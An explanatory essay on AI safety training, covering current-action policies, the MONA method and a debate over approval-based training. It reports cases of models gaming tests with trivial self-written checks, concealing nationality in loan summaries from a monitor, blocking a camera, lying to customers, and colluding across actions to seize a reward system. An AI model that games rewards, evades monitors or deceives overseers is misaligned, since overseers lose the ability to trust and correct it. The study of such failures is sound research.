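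If training included the next action's approval in the return, the gradient would be p(1 − p)(5γ − 1). At γ = 1, the same update would raise the chance of writing the notes from 50% to 88%, and a current-action policy would write them too, since they would now bring it more credit. It would stop only if γ fell below 1/5. So the two policies behave differently in this example because training gives the first action no credit for the next action's approval. Having several scores is not enough to produce that difference. The example also assumes that the overseer does not see what the notes are for. An overseer who predicted their benefit could include it in the first score, which would remove the conflict.

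Mallen suggests that developers could deliberately use this kind of training, through MONA, to favour current-action policies, though he adds that it might equally produce a mix of other drives. For real work, they could then set the separate approval to zero or nearly zero and tell the model they had done so, perhaps with a little further training. Each action's return would then equal the reward for the whole episode. Cooperating across steps would raise that return, so the policy would cooperate just as an episode-reward policy does.

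### How clipping could set actions against each other

Mallen also thinks ordinary training could create such conflicts by accident. Many algorithms limit, or "clip", how strongly any one action can affect the policy, since a few extreme results could otherwise cause a large and harmful change. If the limit takes effect for some actions but not others, a shared reward may no longer create the same incentives for all of them.

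Suppose that training limits every advantage to between −2 and +2, and that the episode's only reward comes at the end. When the policy took an early action, the critic estimated a final reward of 15. Something then went wrong, and the estimate fell to 12. At a later step, the policy can either secure a reward of 13 or gamble on an even chance of 18 or 11, which averages 14.5. Its other options are worse.

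Without the cap, the gamble is better for both actions. It gives the early action an average advantage of −0.5, compared with −2 for the certain option, and the later action +2.5, compared with +1. With the cap, the gamble's two outcomes count as +2 and −2 for the early action, and their average of 0 is still better than −2. For the later action, they count as +2 and −1, and their average of +0.5 is worse than the certain +1. Training therefore reinforces playing safe at the later step, even though the gamble is better for the early action and for the episode as a whole.

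This supports Mallen's point that small details of an algorithm can make actions conflict. It also weakens the claim that return screens off selection. A policy that maximized its return at the later step would gamble, because 14.5 is more than 13, and training would reinforce it less than a policy that played safe. Mallen acknowledges the problem in a footnote. Above the limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement, so clipping might favour a policy that directly seeks to influence the model's future behaviour, or one that cares about return only up to a point.

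The size of the effect in practice is unclear, and Mallen gives no estimate. Many algorithms used on language models give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a cap on the advantage affects all the tokens equally and creates no conflict. PPO's standard limit applies to each action separately. It stops reinforcing an action once its probability has changed by about 20% in a round of training, so an action at 1% can rise to roughly 1.2% and one at 50% to roughly 60%. But this mostly affects how far each action's probability moves, and I expect conflicts over which action is best to be smaller than in the example with the notes.

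### What one selfish action could do

Mallen thinks current-action policies are safer mainly because seizing control from people would take many actions. An episode-reward policy could attempt it in a long enough episode, because all its actions would be aimed at the same reward. A current-action policy would have to succeed within one action, which Mallen considers nearly impossible, or its actions would have to collude. A single action also leaves little room to reason about colluding and to carry out a share of the plan.

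The difficulty of collusion only partly reassures Mallen. Suppose that some of a policy's early actions help later ones gain control of the system that assigns reward. At the later steps, the policy could give the early actions a high reward, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver on reaching town but has no reason to pay once there. If the policy foresees this at the early steps, it won't help. Collusion also faces a free-rider problem, because if every action will receive the maximum reward anyway, the policy would prefer at each step to leave the risk of getting caught to the other steps.

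Mallen argues that both obstacles are weak because a policy with full control of the reward system could reward every action that helped while giving up almost nothing. Even a slight concern for other actions, or a habit of accepting deals that benefit everyone and require little sacrifice, might be enough to make it do so. The policy could also try to reward each action according to its contribution, although it might judge the contributions badly. Mallen concludes that collusion is quite plausible.

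In May 2026, Mallen wrote in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that selfishness "isn't a decisive obstacle", since sufficiently capable systems could probably find a way to cooperate. One copy of a model with larger ambitions might promise reward to the others in return for help, and the promise would be credible because keeping it would take very few resources. Training could also remove the selfishness. If developers kept training a model while it was in use, and credited each action with its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model might come to treat the entire deployment as one episode, and all its actions would then serve the same goal.

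Mallen presents the pure current-action policy as an extreme case to show that selfishness within an episode is possible, and expects real models to have mixed motives. A pure current-action policy would not have to calculate the return on each action from scratch. It could cache most of the reasoning by learning which actions tend to bring high returns, and would then only need to behave as though it wanted them. Mallen still finds the motive somewhat less plausible when an action is a single token, because so little computation goes into each token.

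This doubt conflicts with the argument about safety, because a larger action makes it more plausible that a policy cares only about its current action, but also makes that limit less reassuring. A single token is certainly too little to seize control with, but it is also the action a policy is least likely to care about exclusively. A whole turn gives a model room to think about its return, but during that turn it might also write and run a long program or start other agents working.

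## The view that an overseer's forecast should replace learning from outcomes

MONA, the method that Mallen suggests for favouring current-action policies, was designed to address a different problem. Training on long tasks may teach a model plans that earn high reward in ways its developers would not want and may be unable to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose that developers stop passing later rewards back to earlier actions and rely on an overseer's forecasts instead.

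### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a forerunner. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program would play the move it expects its overseer to rate highest, even if it could find a stronger one. The overseer's judgement therefore limits how well the agent can do.

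Christiano accepted this limit because he expected errors to do less damage. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent should become careless too. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to pursue it with all its ability and to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Christiano was describing how an agent would make decisions, whereas MONA is a method for training one.

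### Crediting each action with a forecast

A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that earn a high return together but would not earn it separately. The first step is worth taking only for the sake of the second, so training has little reason to reinforce it unless credit for the second step reaches it. Ordinary training provides that credit by scoring each action by its return, whereas one-step training keeps only the immediate reward, r_t. MONA, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", adds a forecast:

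r_t + f_t

f_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In most of the experiments, the researchers let the model attempt the whole task, split the record into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward and ran an ordinary policy gradient update. Each step is therefore a separate episode by Mallen's definition.

If the overseer in the two-step task forecasts 3 for PREPARE and 0 for TAKE, a policy with a 10% chance of PREPARE gets a gradient of 0.09 × (3 − 1) = +0.18 on the PREPARE logit. Ordinary training at γ = 1 gives the same gradient, but there the 3 comes from the reward actually received at the second step. If the overseer sees little point in PREPARE and forecasts 0.5, the gradient is −0.045, and training removes PREPARE regardless of the reward it would have led to.

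A policy can also learn faster from a forecast than from outcomes. In the version of the task with USE and WASTE, ordinary training at first makes PREPARE less likely, because the policy usually wastes the opportunity that PREPARE creates. If an overseer expects the policy to learn USE and therefore forecasts 3, the gradient favours PREPARE from the first update.

The policy's final performance depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if each forecast equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, because r_t + f_t then equals Q*.

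They also prove a weaker result for forecasts based on an imperfect policy, such as the overseer's own way of finishing the task. By the policy improvement theorem, MONA always does at least as well as that policy. Suppose the overseer would choose USE only half the time, and so forecasts 1.5 for PREPARE. That is more than the 1 from TAKE, so the model learns PREPARE. At the second step it learns USE, which earns 3 immediately, while the overseer would have averaged 1.5. But MONA can fall well short of the best policy. If the overseer would choose USE only one time in five, the forecast for PREPARE is 0.6, so the model learns TAKE and earns 1.

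### What the overseer may look at

Farquhar and colleagues say the forecast can come from many sources, including hand-written rules, human ratings, models trained to predict those ratings, other AI systems, and even an entire research project on the consequences of a single action. The model may explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. But the overseer must not use the action's actual outcome, which rules out several existing methods for automatically scoring individual steps.

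Theorem 3.1 makes the reason for this rule more precise, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A model has a "control incentive" on some part of the diagram if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that part, to something that counts towards its score. Under ordinary training, the present action affects the next state, each state affects the one after it, and every state produces a reward that counts, so the model has a control incentive on all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The paths to them run through the state that the action immediately produces but no later state, so at this step the model gains nothing by influencing what happens afterwards.

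The proof takes only a few lines, because the diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer checks the results before scoring the action, that arrow exists and the theorem no longer applies. The approval also remains open to manipulation, because a model can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will.

### Easy tests for its own program

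Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings that each allowed a multi-step hack. In both experiments with language models, the two methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the second step's score also counted towards the first step.

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation, with ten to twenty independent tests for each. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

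The tests counted for a tenth as much as the program. Suppose two sets of tests are both fully correct, so each earns 0.1, but the model's program would pass all of the easy set and only 60% of the thorough one. Ignoring length, ordinary training credits the model with 1.1 for writing the easy tests and 0.7 for the thorough ones, while one-step training credits it with 0.1 for either. The length penalty further favored easy tests, because they allowed much shorter programs. It took off 0.002 per character, so a 500-character program lost a full point, as much as it could earn by passing every test.

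Under ordinary training, the model learned the hack. After about 500 updates, it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always return the same value. Over ten runs with different random seeds, models given ordinary training scored high on their own tests and low on the independent ones. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on the independent ones, and the MONA program for the sorting problem did sort the list.

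The two methods differed only in whether they passed credit back, so this is good evidence that doing so caused the hack. It is weaker evidence that approval can guide a model. The test scores ignored coverage, so one-step training did not reward thorough tests, and may even have slightly favoured simple ones because they are easier to get right. MONA's tests probably stayed reasonable because the model already wrote reasonable tests before training. If it had started out writing easy tests, this set-up would have done little to stop it, because easy tests would not have lowered its reward at the step where it wrote them.

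### Biased loan decisions

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only that summary to decide whether to accept the application. The researchers generated the applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped 30% of the labels at random and assigned each applicant a nationality that matched the final label. Comparing income with expenses therefore gave the correct label 70% of the time, while nationality always gave it. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A fixed language model served as a monitor and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality or hinted at it.

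The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of its summaries carried information about nationality to the second step in a form the monitor did not catch. To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The ordinarily trained model then did much worse. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to its score. Both results held over five random seeds.

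The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still concealed it. They think the model probably tended to avoid the subject even before this training.

They also checked whether the hack depended on coordination between the two steps by giving the summaries to a copy of Gemini that had not gone through this training. Early in ordinary training, the copy earned almost as much reward from the summaries as the trained model did, so the summaries influenced even a model that had not been trained to read them. Later, the trained model earned much more than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way. A similar gap, about half of the trained model's reward, appeared under MONA. There the summaries were neutral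 and the model had learned to make better decisions from them, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a model is hacking.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a simple simulated world with episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid can push two boxes into a hole, gaining a reward of 1 for each box and losing 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver both. The second box's reward equals the penalty for 100 steps, so blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever the agent has enough time to deliver both boxes.

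Farquhar and colleagues based the forecasts on a corrected reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They worked out the best policy for that reward and used its value in each position as the approval. They varied how many steps of reward the training counted, up to the full 50. They also added random errors to the forecasts and show results for standard deviations of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

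With perfect forecasts and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the forecasts contained errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that inaccurate forecasts can still work well, but this depends on training with a horizon longer than one step. Correct forecasts for neighbouring positions often differ by only about 0.01, the penalty for one more step. An error of 0.3 is thirty times as large, so an agent that relies on a single forecast would usually miss the difference. A longer horizon helps because the agent then learns from the actual reward for delivering a box and, if the horizon is long enough, from the reward for the second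 box too.

The best horizon also depends on the hack. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the number needed to block the camera varied from one to three. When the agent needed more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Developers of a real system would not know in advance how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the option that looks best over two steps turns out badly at the third.

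The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, and averaged ten runs of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final figures from DeepMind's released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it never hacked, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

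These runs started from an agent that had not yet learned to hack, so MONA might have worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. To test this, the researchers started another set of runs from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many updates as it took to learn the task from scratch. Unlike in the programming experiment, the first step of the hack scored worse than the alternative, because moving a box towards the camera did not bring the intended delivery closer, while moving it towards the hole did. MONA can therefore remove an existing hack if the overseer scores its first step below the alternatives, even if the overseer does not know the step is part of a hack.

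Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, produced no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hidden signals in their bids, but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training two agents together over much longer episodes. All the clear evidence from language models therefore comes from tasks with only two steps.

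### When an outcome supplies the forecast

One version of the loan experiment changed only where the approval came from. A model that training did not update read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still used one-step scores and did not reward the model being trained for helping itself at later steps.

The hack returned quickly. The model learned to write summaries that never mentioned nationality but still led the frozen model to decide by it. Changing the nationality on the applications confirmed this. The hack did not appear when a language model rated the summaries and nobody checked what decision they led to.

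The policy improvement theorem helps to explain why. An action's average score was its immediate reward plus the value of the next state under the frozen model's policy, which is the action's Q-value under that policy. A model that maximizes this score does at least as well as the frozen model on the measured reward, which in this experiment favoured using nationality. In the two-step task, suppose PREPARE is the first half of a hack and the frozen model completes the hack half the time, though no one intended it to. PREPARE then scores 1.5 on average and TAKE scores 1, so one-step training reinforces the hack. An overseer who saw no reason to choose PREPARE would have forecast 0, and training would have removed it.

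Camera Dropbox avoided this problem because its forecasts came from a policy for the corrected reward. If the researchers had used the best policy for the reward used in training, the forecasts would have favored blocking the camera. The proof that MONA can be optimal would still have held, because "optimal" there means optimal for the training reward, including any hacks it allows. The method's safety therefore depends on forecasts of what people actually want, and the researchers assumed such forecasts were available in the gridworld experiment.

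Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | The model learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the model carries on | The model learns only plans whose point the overseer can see |
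| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict high reward from a hack without pointing out that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task, for real or in a simulator, and uses the resulting reward | The model can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are almost those of ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator does not reproduce |
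| Lets the model finish the task for real | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. The frozen model in the loan experiment is an example of the fourth. The third is awkward for their proposal, because they also recommend prediction markets to get better forecasts. Traders who noticed nationality in a summary might correctly predict a high reward and not explain why. The overseer would then approve the hack without looking at an outcome.

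### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could have written a program that recognised each of its tests and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones if each step is small enough to judge. Each step must also be too small for the model to do unacceptable damage within it. They accept that this could severely restrict a very capable system, and they don't know how small its steps would have to be.

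A related safeguard is to limit what the model can do during a step. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on an earlier form of the same idea, identifies "boxing" as one of the idea's essential ingredients. Boxing means isolating the system from the outside world while it thinks. Without it, the system could act during a long step of thinking before anyone had approved the action.

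MONA also discards good plans that the overseer cannot recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move. Go has an exact rule for who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. On a task with an unreliable reward, a strange plan with a high score might be brilliant or a hack. They assume that people will often be unable to tell which, and MONA discards both kinds.

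Finally, the method does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. An action that looks good to the overseer may happen to be the first step of a hack, although Farquhar and colleagues think a model is very unlikely to find a dangerous long-term hack by accident. A model may also have acquired aims of its own that lead it to plan across steps, and one-step training does not rule this out. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this concern to the researcher Richard Ngo.

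Because of these costs, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. For example, a model may learn to compress malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA the model has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code does not make the action look more useful to the overseer.

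### Forecasts from imperfect overseers

The forecasts in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could perform. Heath replaced them with learned forecasts. Two simple statistical models estimated, for each action, the probability that it belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between these probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

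This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent's average true return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 it would get by wandering for all 50 steps, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. Most configurations were run only once, and none had more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack or both.

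Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) challenge the reliance on forecasts more directly in *RLHS*, arguing that an overseer who must predict consequences is easy to mislead because the prediction depends partly on what the model has just told them. They trained shopping assistants based on the language model Llama 2, using a larger model to play the customers. If a customer bought a product that met their requirement, they scored the true benefit as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

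When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required. In the alternative method, a model simulated what happened after the purchase, and customers rated the assistant only after seeing the result. With these ratings, the true benefit rose during training and became positive. Assistants trained this way also brought greater benefit and satisfaction in a separate study with human participants.

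Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer in this way is a single-step hack, which MONA never claimed to prevent, and that showing overseers the outcome brings back multi-step hacks. They would keep the forecasts and make them harder to manipulate, for example by giving overseers better tools for checking a model's claims. Their loan experiment supports the reply, but the two experiments differ in how reliable the outcome was. A customer who has the television at home can see whether it has 8K resolution, so the outcome corrected the customer's mistaken forecast. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded discrimination, and approval that ignored the outcome kept discrimination out of the summaries. An overseer's forecast is therefore the better training signal only where people judge a proposed action more reliably than they judge its results.

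## The view that a forecast of consequences restores what one-step training removes

An overseer who forecasts well enough to train a capable agent may bring back the incentives that developers wanted one-step training to remove. Richard Ngo made this argument in 2020, and the MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues cites his doubts. Rohin Shah, who later became that paper's senior author, and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the argument in a written exchange. All three agreed that one-step training need not produce a model that considers only the present step, but they disagreed about whether it makes dangerous behaviour less likely in other ways.

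### What the overseer has to know

In Ngo's version of one-step training, the overseer gives each action a score, M(s,a), without seeing how the rest of the attempt goes, so the score has to cover everything the action will lead to. If an agent sends an email, for example, the overseer has to decide immediately whether it was a good email. In ordinary training, the overseer could give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply, and reward the agent then.

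Ngo considers this a serious handicap. Developers can train a Go program on outcomes with only a rule for deciding who won. Training it one step at a time would require them to know how good each move is, and Ngo thinks this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. In general, the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

Suppose the overseer is that good, and the agent's job is to collect berries. A reward for each berry gives a long-horizon learner a reason to acquire tools and influence, because these help it collect more. An overseer who correctly forecasts what will lead to more berries, and approves of it, will also approve of acquiring tools and influence. An overseer who doesn't see their value won't approve of them, but can't train the agent to be very good at collecting berries either. Ngo accepts that most ways of scoring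 actions are harmless, but thinks this is little comfort if none of the harmless ones describe the behaviour developers want.

### Converting approval into reward

Ngo backs this up with a piece of mathematics. For any approval function M, there is a reward that gives a long-horizon learner the same best policy. To find it, start from the equation for optimal values, with V*(s′) written out as the largest Q* among the next actions a′:

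Q*(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q*(s′,a′)

Now put M in place of Q* and solve for R:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

At the last step of an episode there is no next action, so the subtracted term is 0.

M satisfies the equation for this reward by construction, and working backwards through an episode shows that no other function does. At the last step, the optimal value of an action is its reward, which equals M. One step earlier, the optimal value is R plus γ times the largest M at the last step. The second term cancels the term subtracted in R, leaving M, and the same happens at every earlier step. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves the equivalent result for tasks that never end, as long as γ is below 1. The long-horizon learner's best policy is therefore to take the action with the highest approval in every state, which is also what one-step training on M favours.

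In the two-step task at γ = 1, a perfect overseer gives TAKE an approval of 1 and PREPARE an approval of 3. At the second step, where the policy has no choice, approval equals the reward.

| Action | Approval | Highest approval at the next step | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| PREPARE | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Second step after TAKE | 0 | none | 0 |
| Second step after PREPARE | 3 | none | 3 |

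The last column contains the task's original rewards.

The subtraction is essential. If the developers simply gave the approvals to a long-horizon learner as rewards, PREPARE would bring a total of 6, because the 3 would count once as a forecast and again when it arrived. With the subtraction, the converted rewards over an episode add up to

M(s_0,a_0) − Σ γ^t [max M(s_t,a) − M(s_t,a_t)]

with the sum running over every step after the first. The learner gets the approval for its first action and then loses something whenever a later action is not the one with the highest approval. It gains nothing extra by reaching a state where the overseer gives high scores.

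The conversion also works when the overseer is wrong. Suppose the overseer gives PREPARE only 0.5 and scores everything else correctly. The converted reward for PREPARE is then 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and its total is −2.5 + 3 = 0.5. The long-horizon learner therefore chooses TAKE, as the one-step learner does. So every approval function has a matching reward. But that reward is certain to have the same best policy as the developers' own reward only if the approvals are perfect.

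*From r to Q* (2024) shows that for language models, when each state is the text so far, every reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal value function, and vice versa. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that in tasks involving chance, the optimal values determine the reward except for how it is distributed over the possible next states. For example, if an action leads to two states equally often, a reward of 2 for reaching either state gives the same optimal values as a reward of 4 for one and 0 for the other.

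Turner objected that the conversion also works for policies that do not seek power. If an overseer gives every action a fixed random score between 0 and 1, the formula still produces a reward for which the resulting policy is optimal, yet a policy that acts at random is not trying to gain power. Turner added that the formula often needs a reward that depends on the action itself as well as on its outcome. If two actions lead to the same state and the overseer prefers one of them, no reward based only on states can reflect that preference. Developers who write a reward usually specify an outcome they want, and Turner thinks such rewards are the most likely to produce dangerous maximizers.

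This objection seems right. An approval function isn't dangerous just because a matching reward exists, so Ngo's conclusion has to rest on the argument about berries, where the danger comes from how a competent overseer decides what to approve.

### Moving foresight from the learner to the reward

Reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, gives another view of the same equivalence. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode these bonuses cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change. They also prove that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further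 assumptions about the task.

The most useful potential is the optimal value of each state. In the two-step task at γ = 1, that value is 3 at the start, 3 after PREPARE and 0 after TAKE. The reward for TAKE becomes 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, and the reward for PREPARE becomes 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. The reward of 3 at the second step becomes 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. Even a policy that considers only immediate reward would now choose PREPARE.

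The new reward for each action is its advantage under the best policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the discount factor then no longer affects which policy is best. The immediate reward contains all the information needed to act well, so a developer can leave the foresight to the learner, put it all in the reward, or divide it between the two without changing the best policy. This supports Ngo's claim that perfect approval only changes where the foresight comes from.

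Bonuses that don't have this form can reward the wrong behaviour. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and receives 100 at the goal. If it also receives a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = +1, so a long-horizon learner would rather go back and forth than finish. With a matching deduction of 3 for each move back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it earned rewards for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away.

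A one-step learner with the same faulty bonus would reach the goal, because it compares +2 for moving forward with −1 for moving back and goes forward every time. Knox and colleagues found a similar difference when a system's learned estimates of advantages contain errors. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state can work well even where a long-horizon learner using the same scores as rewards would repeat a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. The two methods agree if the highest score in every state is 0. The subtraction in Ngo's conversion prevents such loops, but an ordinary learner given the same approvals without that subtraction can behave much worse.

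### Waiting to see what happens

Delaying the scores makes the overseer's job easier. Ngo uses "semi-myopia" for training in which each action still receives only its own score, but the overseer watches the whole attempt before giving any scores. The overseer can then judge a speech by the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it. Shah had assumed that one-step training could work this way. In his view, a fair comparison should give both kinds of training the same information, and most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use their rewards until an attempt is over.

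Ngo replied that this gives up the protection. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that together falsely convince the overseer that the situation is excellent. An overseer who has watched all ten will give each a high score for its contribution, and training will reinforce them all. Ordinary training would have done the same by giving a high reward at the end and crediting it to the earlier actions. The overseer has assigned credit across steps, even though the algorithm does not. The MONA loan experiment supports this, since the hack returned when approval was based on the outcome of a frozen model's decision.

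Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should score the actions before that many have passed. Ngo doubts that scoring early is enough. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it, and gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate the overseer.

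The overseer might predict that propaganda will appear without predicting its exact wording. Ngo answers that the propaganda could help sell the book, so the overseer has to understand its effects to score the paragraph properly. Predictions too vague to be persuasive will also be too vague to train the agent on other complicated work. For example, to approve of a particular bolt for a rocket, the overseer must foresee what the bolt will be used for, perhaps months later. Ngo thinks it possible, but unlikely, that forecasts could be precise enough for engineering and still too imprecise to carry a manipulative message.

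The causal theorem in the MONA paper doesn't rule out the novel example, because the model influences the overseer through a prediction made at the present step, not through later states. But the example depends on an overseer who predicts what *this model* will write. In the safest of the methods that Farquhar and colleagues list, the overseer instead judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. An overseer imagining their own next chapters has no reason to fill them with propaganda. This method answers Ngo's point about manipulation, but it concedes his point about capability because it limits the model to the overseer's own plans.

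### Whether mistakes in approval do less harm

Shah accepts the conversion and agrees that forecasting is a handicap when people can specify the right reward. He defends one-step training because of the mistakes people make when they can't. He argues that a simple reward that is slightly wrong often gives a capable agent reason to seek power, while slightly wrong approval seldom does, because the overseer would have to look at an attempt to seize power and approve of it. He mentions a boat-racing agent that went round in circles, which a person scoring each action would not have approved of.

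Shah likewise expects that if the berry-collecting agent tried to take over the world to get more berries, the overseer would disapprove and training would remove the behaviour. Ngo answers that a person who can notice an unauthorised attempt to take power can also give it a negative reward under ordinary training. Shah largely agrees in the case of the boat, but thinks people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards.

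Worst-case mathematics doesn't settle the matter, because the worst possible loss is the same for errors of equal size in rewards and in approvals. Xu shows that an error of size ε in every reward can change the value of an action by up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. An error of ε in an approval changes the approval by only ε, which seems to favour Shah. But the agent relies on a fresh approval at every step, and each time it may choose an action whose true value is up to 2ε below the best. A long-horizon learner with faulty rewards also loses at most 2ε per step, because the errors can make the best policy look worse by ε per step and another look better by ε.

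Equal errors in the scores may not come from equal mistakes by the overseer. Ngo argues that the size of the error in the process that produces the approvals is what matters. If an overseer estimates approval by predicting future outcomes and adding up how good they are, small errors about each outcome accumulate in the forecast just as they would in a long-horizon learner. A single false belief about one state can raise the score of every action that leads to it.

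This reply is strongest if people judge actions mainly by predicting outcomes. Shah thinks they usually don't. Most people reject the idea of killing one person to provide organs for five others, and he doubts that they do so by working out the consequences. Knox and colleagues offer some support for his view. They compare two short stretches of behaviour that each collect a reward of −2, but one wastes four points compared with acting optimally and the other wastes none. They expect people to prefer the second, and they report that a model based on wasted opportunity fits data on human preferences better than one based on collected reward.

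People can apply this kind of judgment when they know what good behaviour looks like. Ngo is concerned with agents that find strategies nobody has thought of. An overseer has no habits for judging such strategies and must predict what the action will lead to. Shah concedes that this is likely if the overseer is less capable than the agent.

### Whether many approvals would add up to a dangerous plan

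Turner defends one-step training differently. He argues that an overseer who gives approval judges each action separately, so a dangerous plan needs approval for every part, whereas under an ordinary reward the whole plan serves a single goal. He contrasts an agent that maximises a reward for "Turner has a fun day" with one that seeks Turner's approval for actions he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He expects the first to take over the world if its reward captures the idea imperfectly, but is not convinced that the second would.

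Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps, and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the overseer approves all ten is one in ten billion. If they all follow from one mistaken belief, which the overseer has a 10% chance of holding, the chance is 10%.

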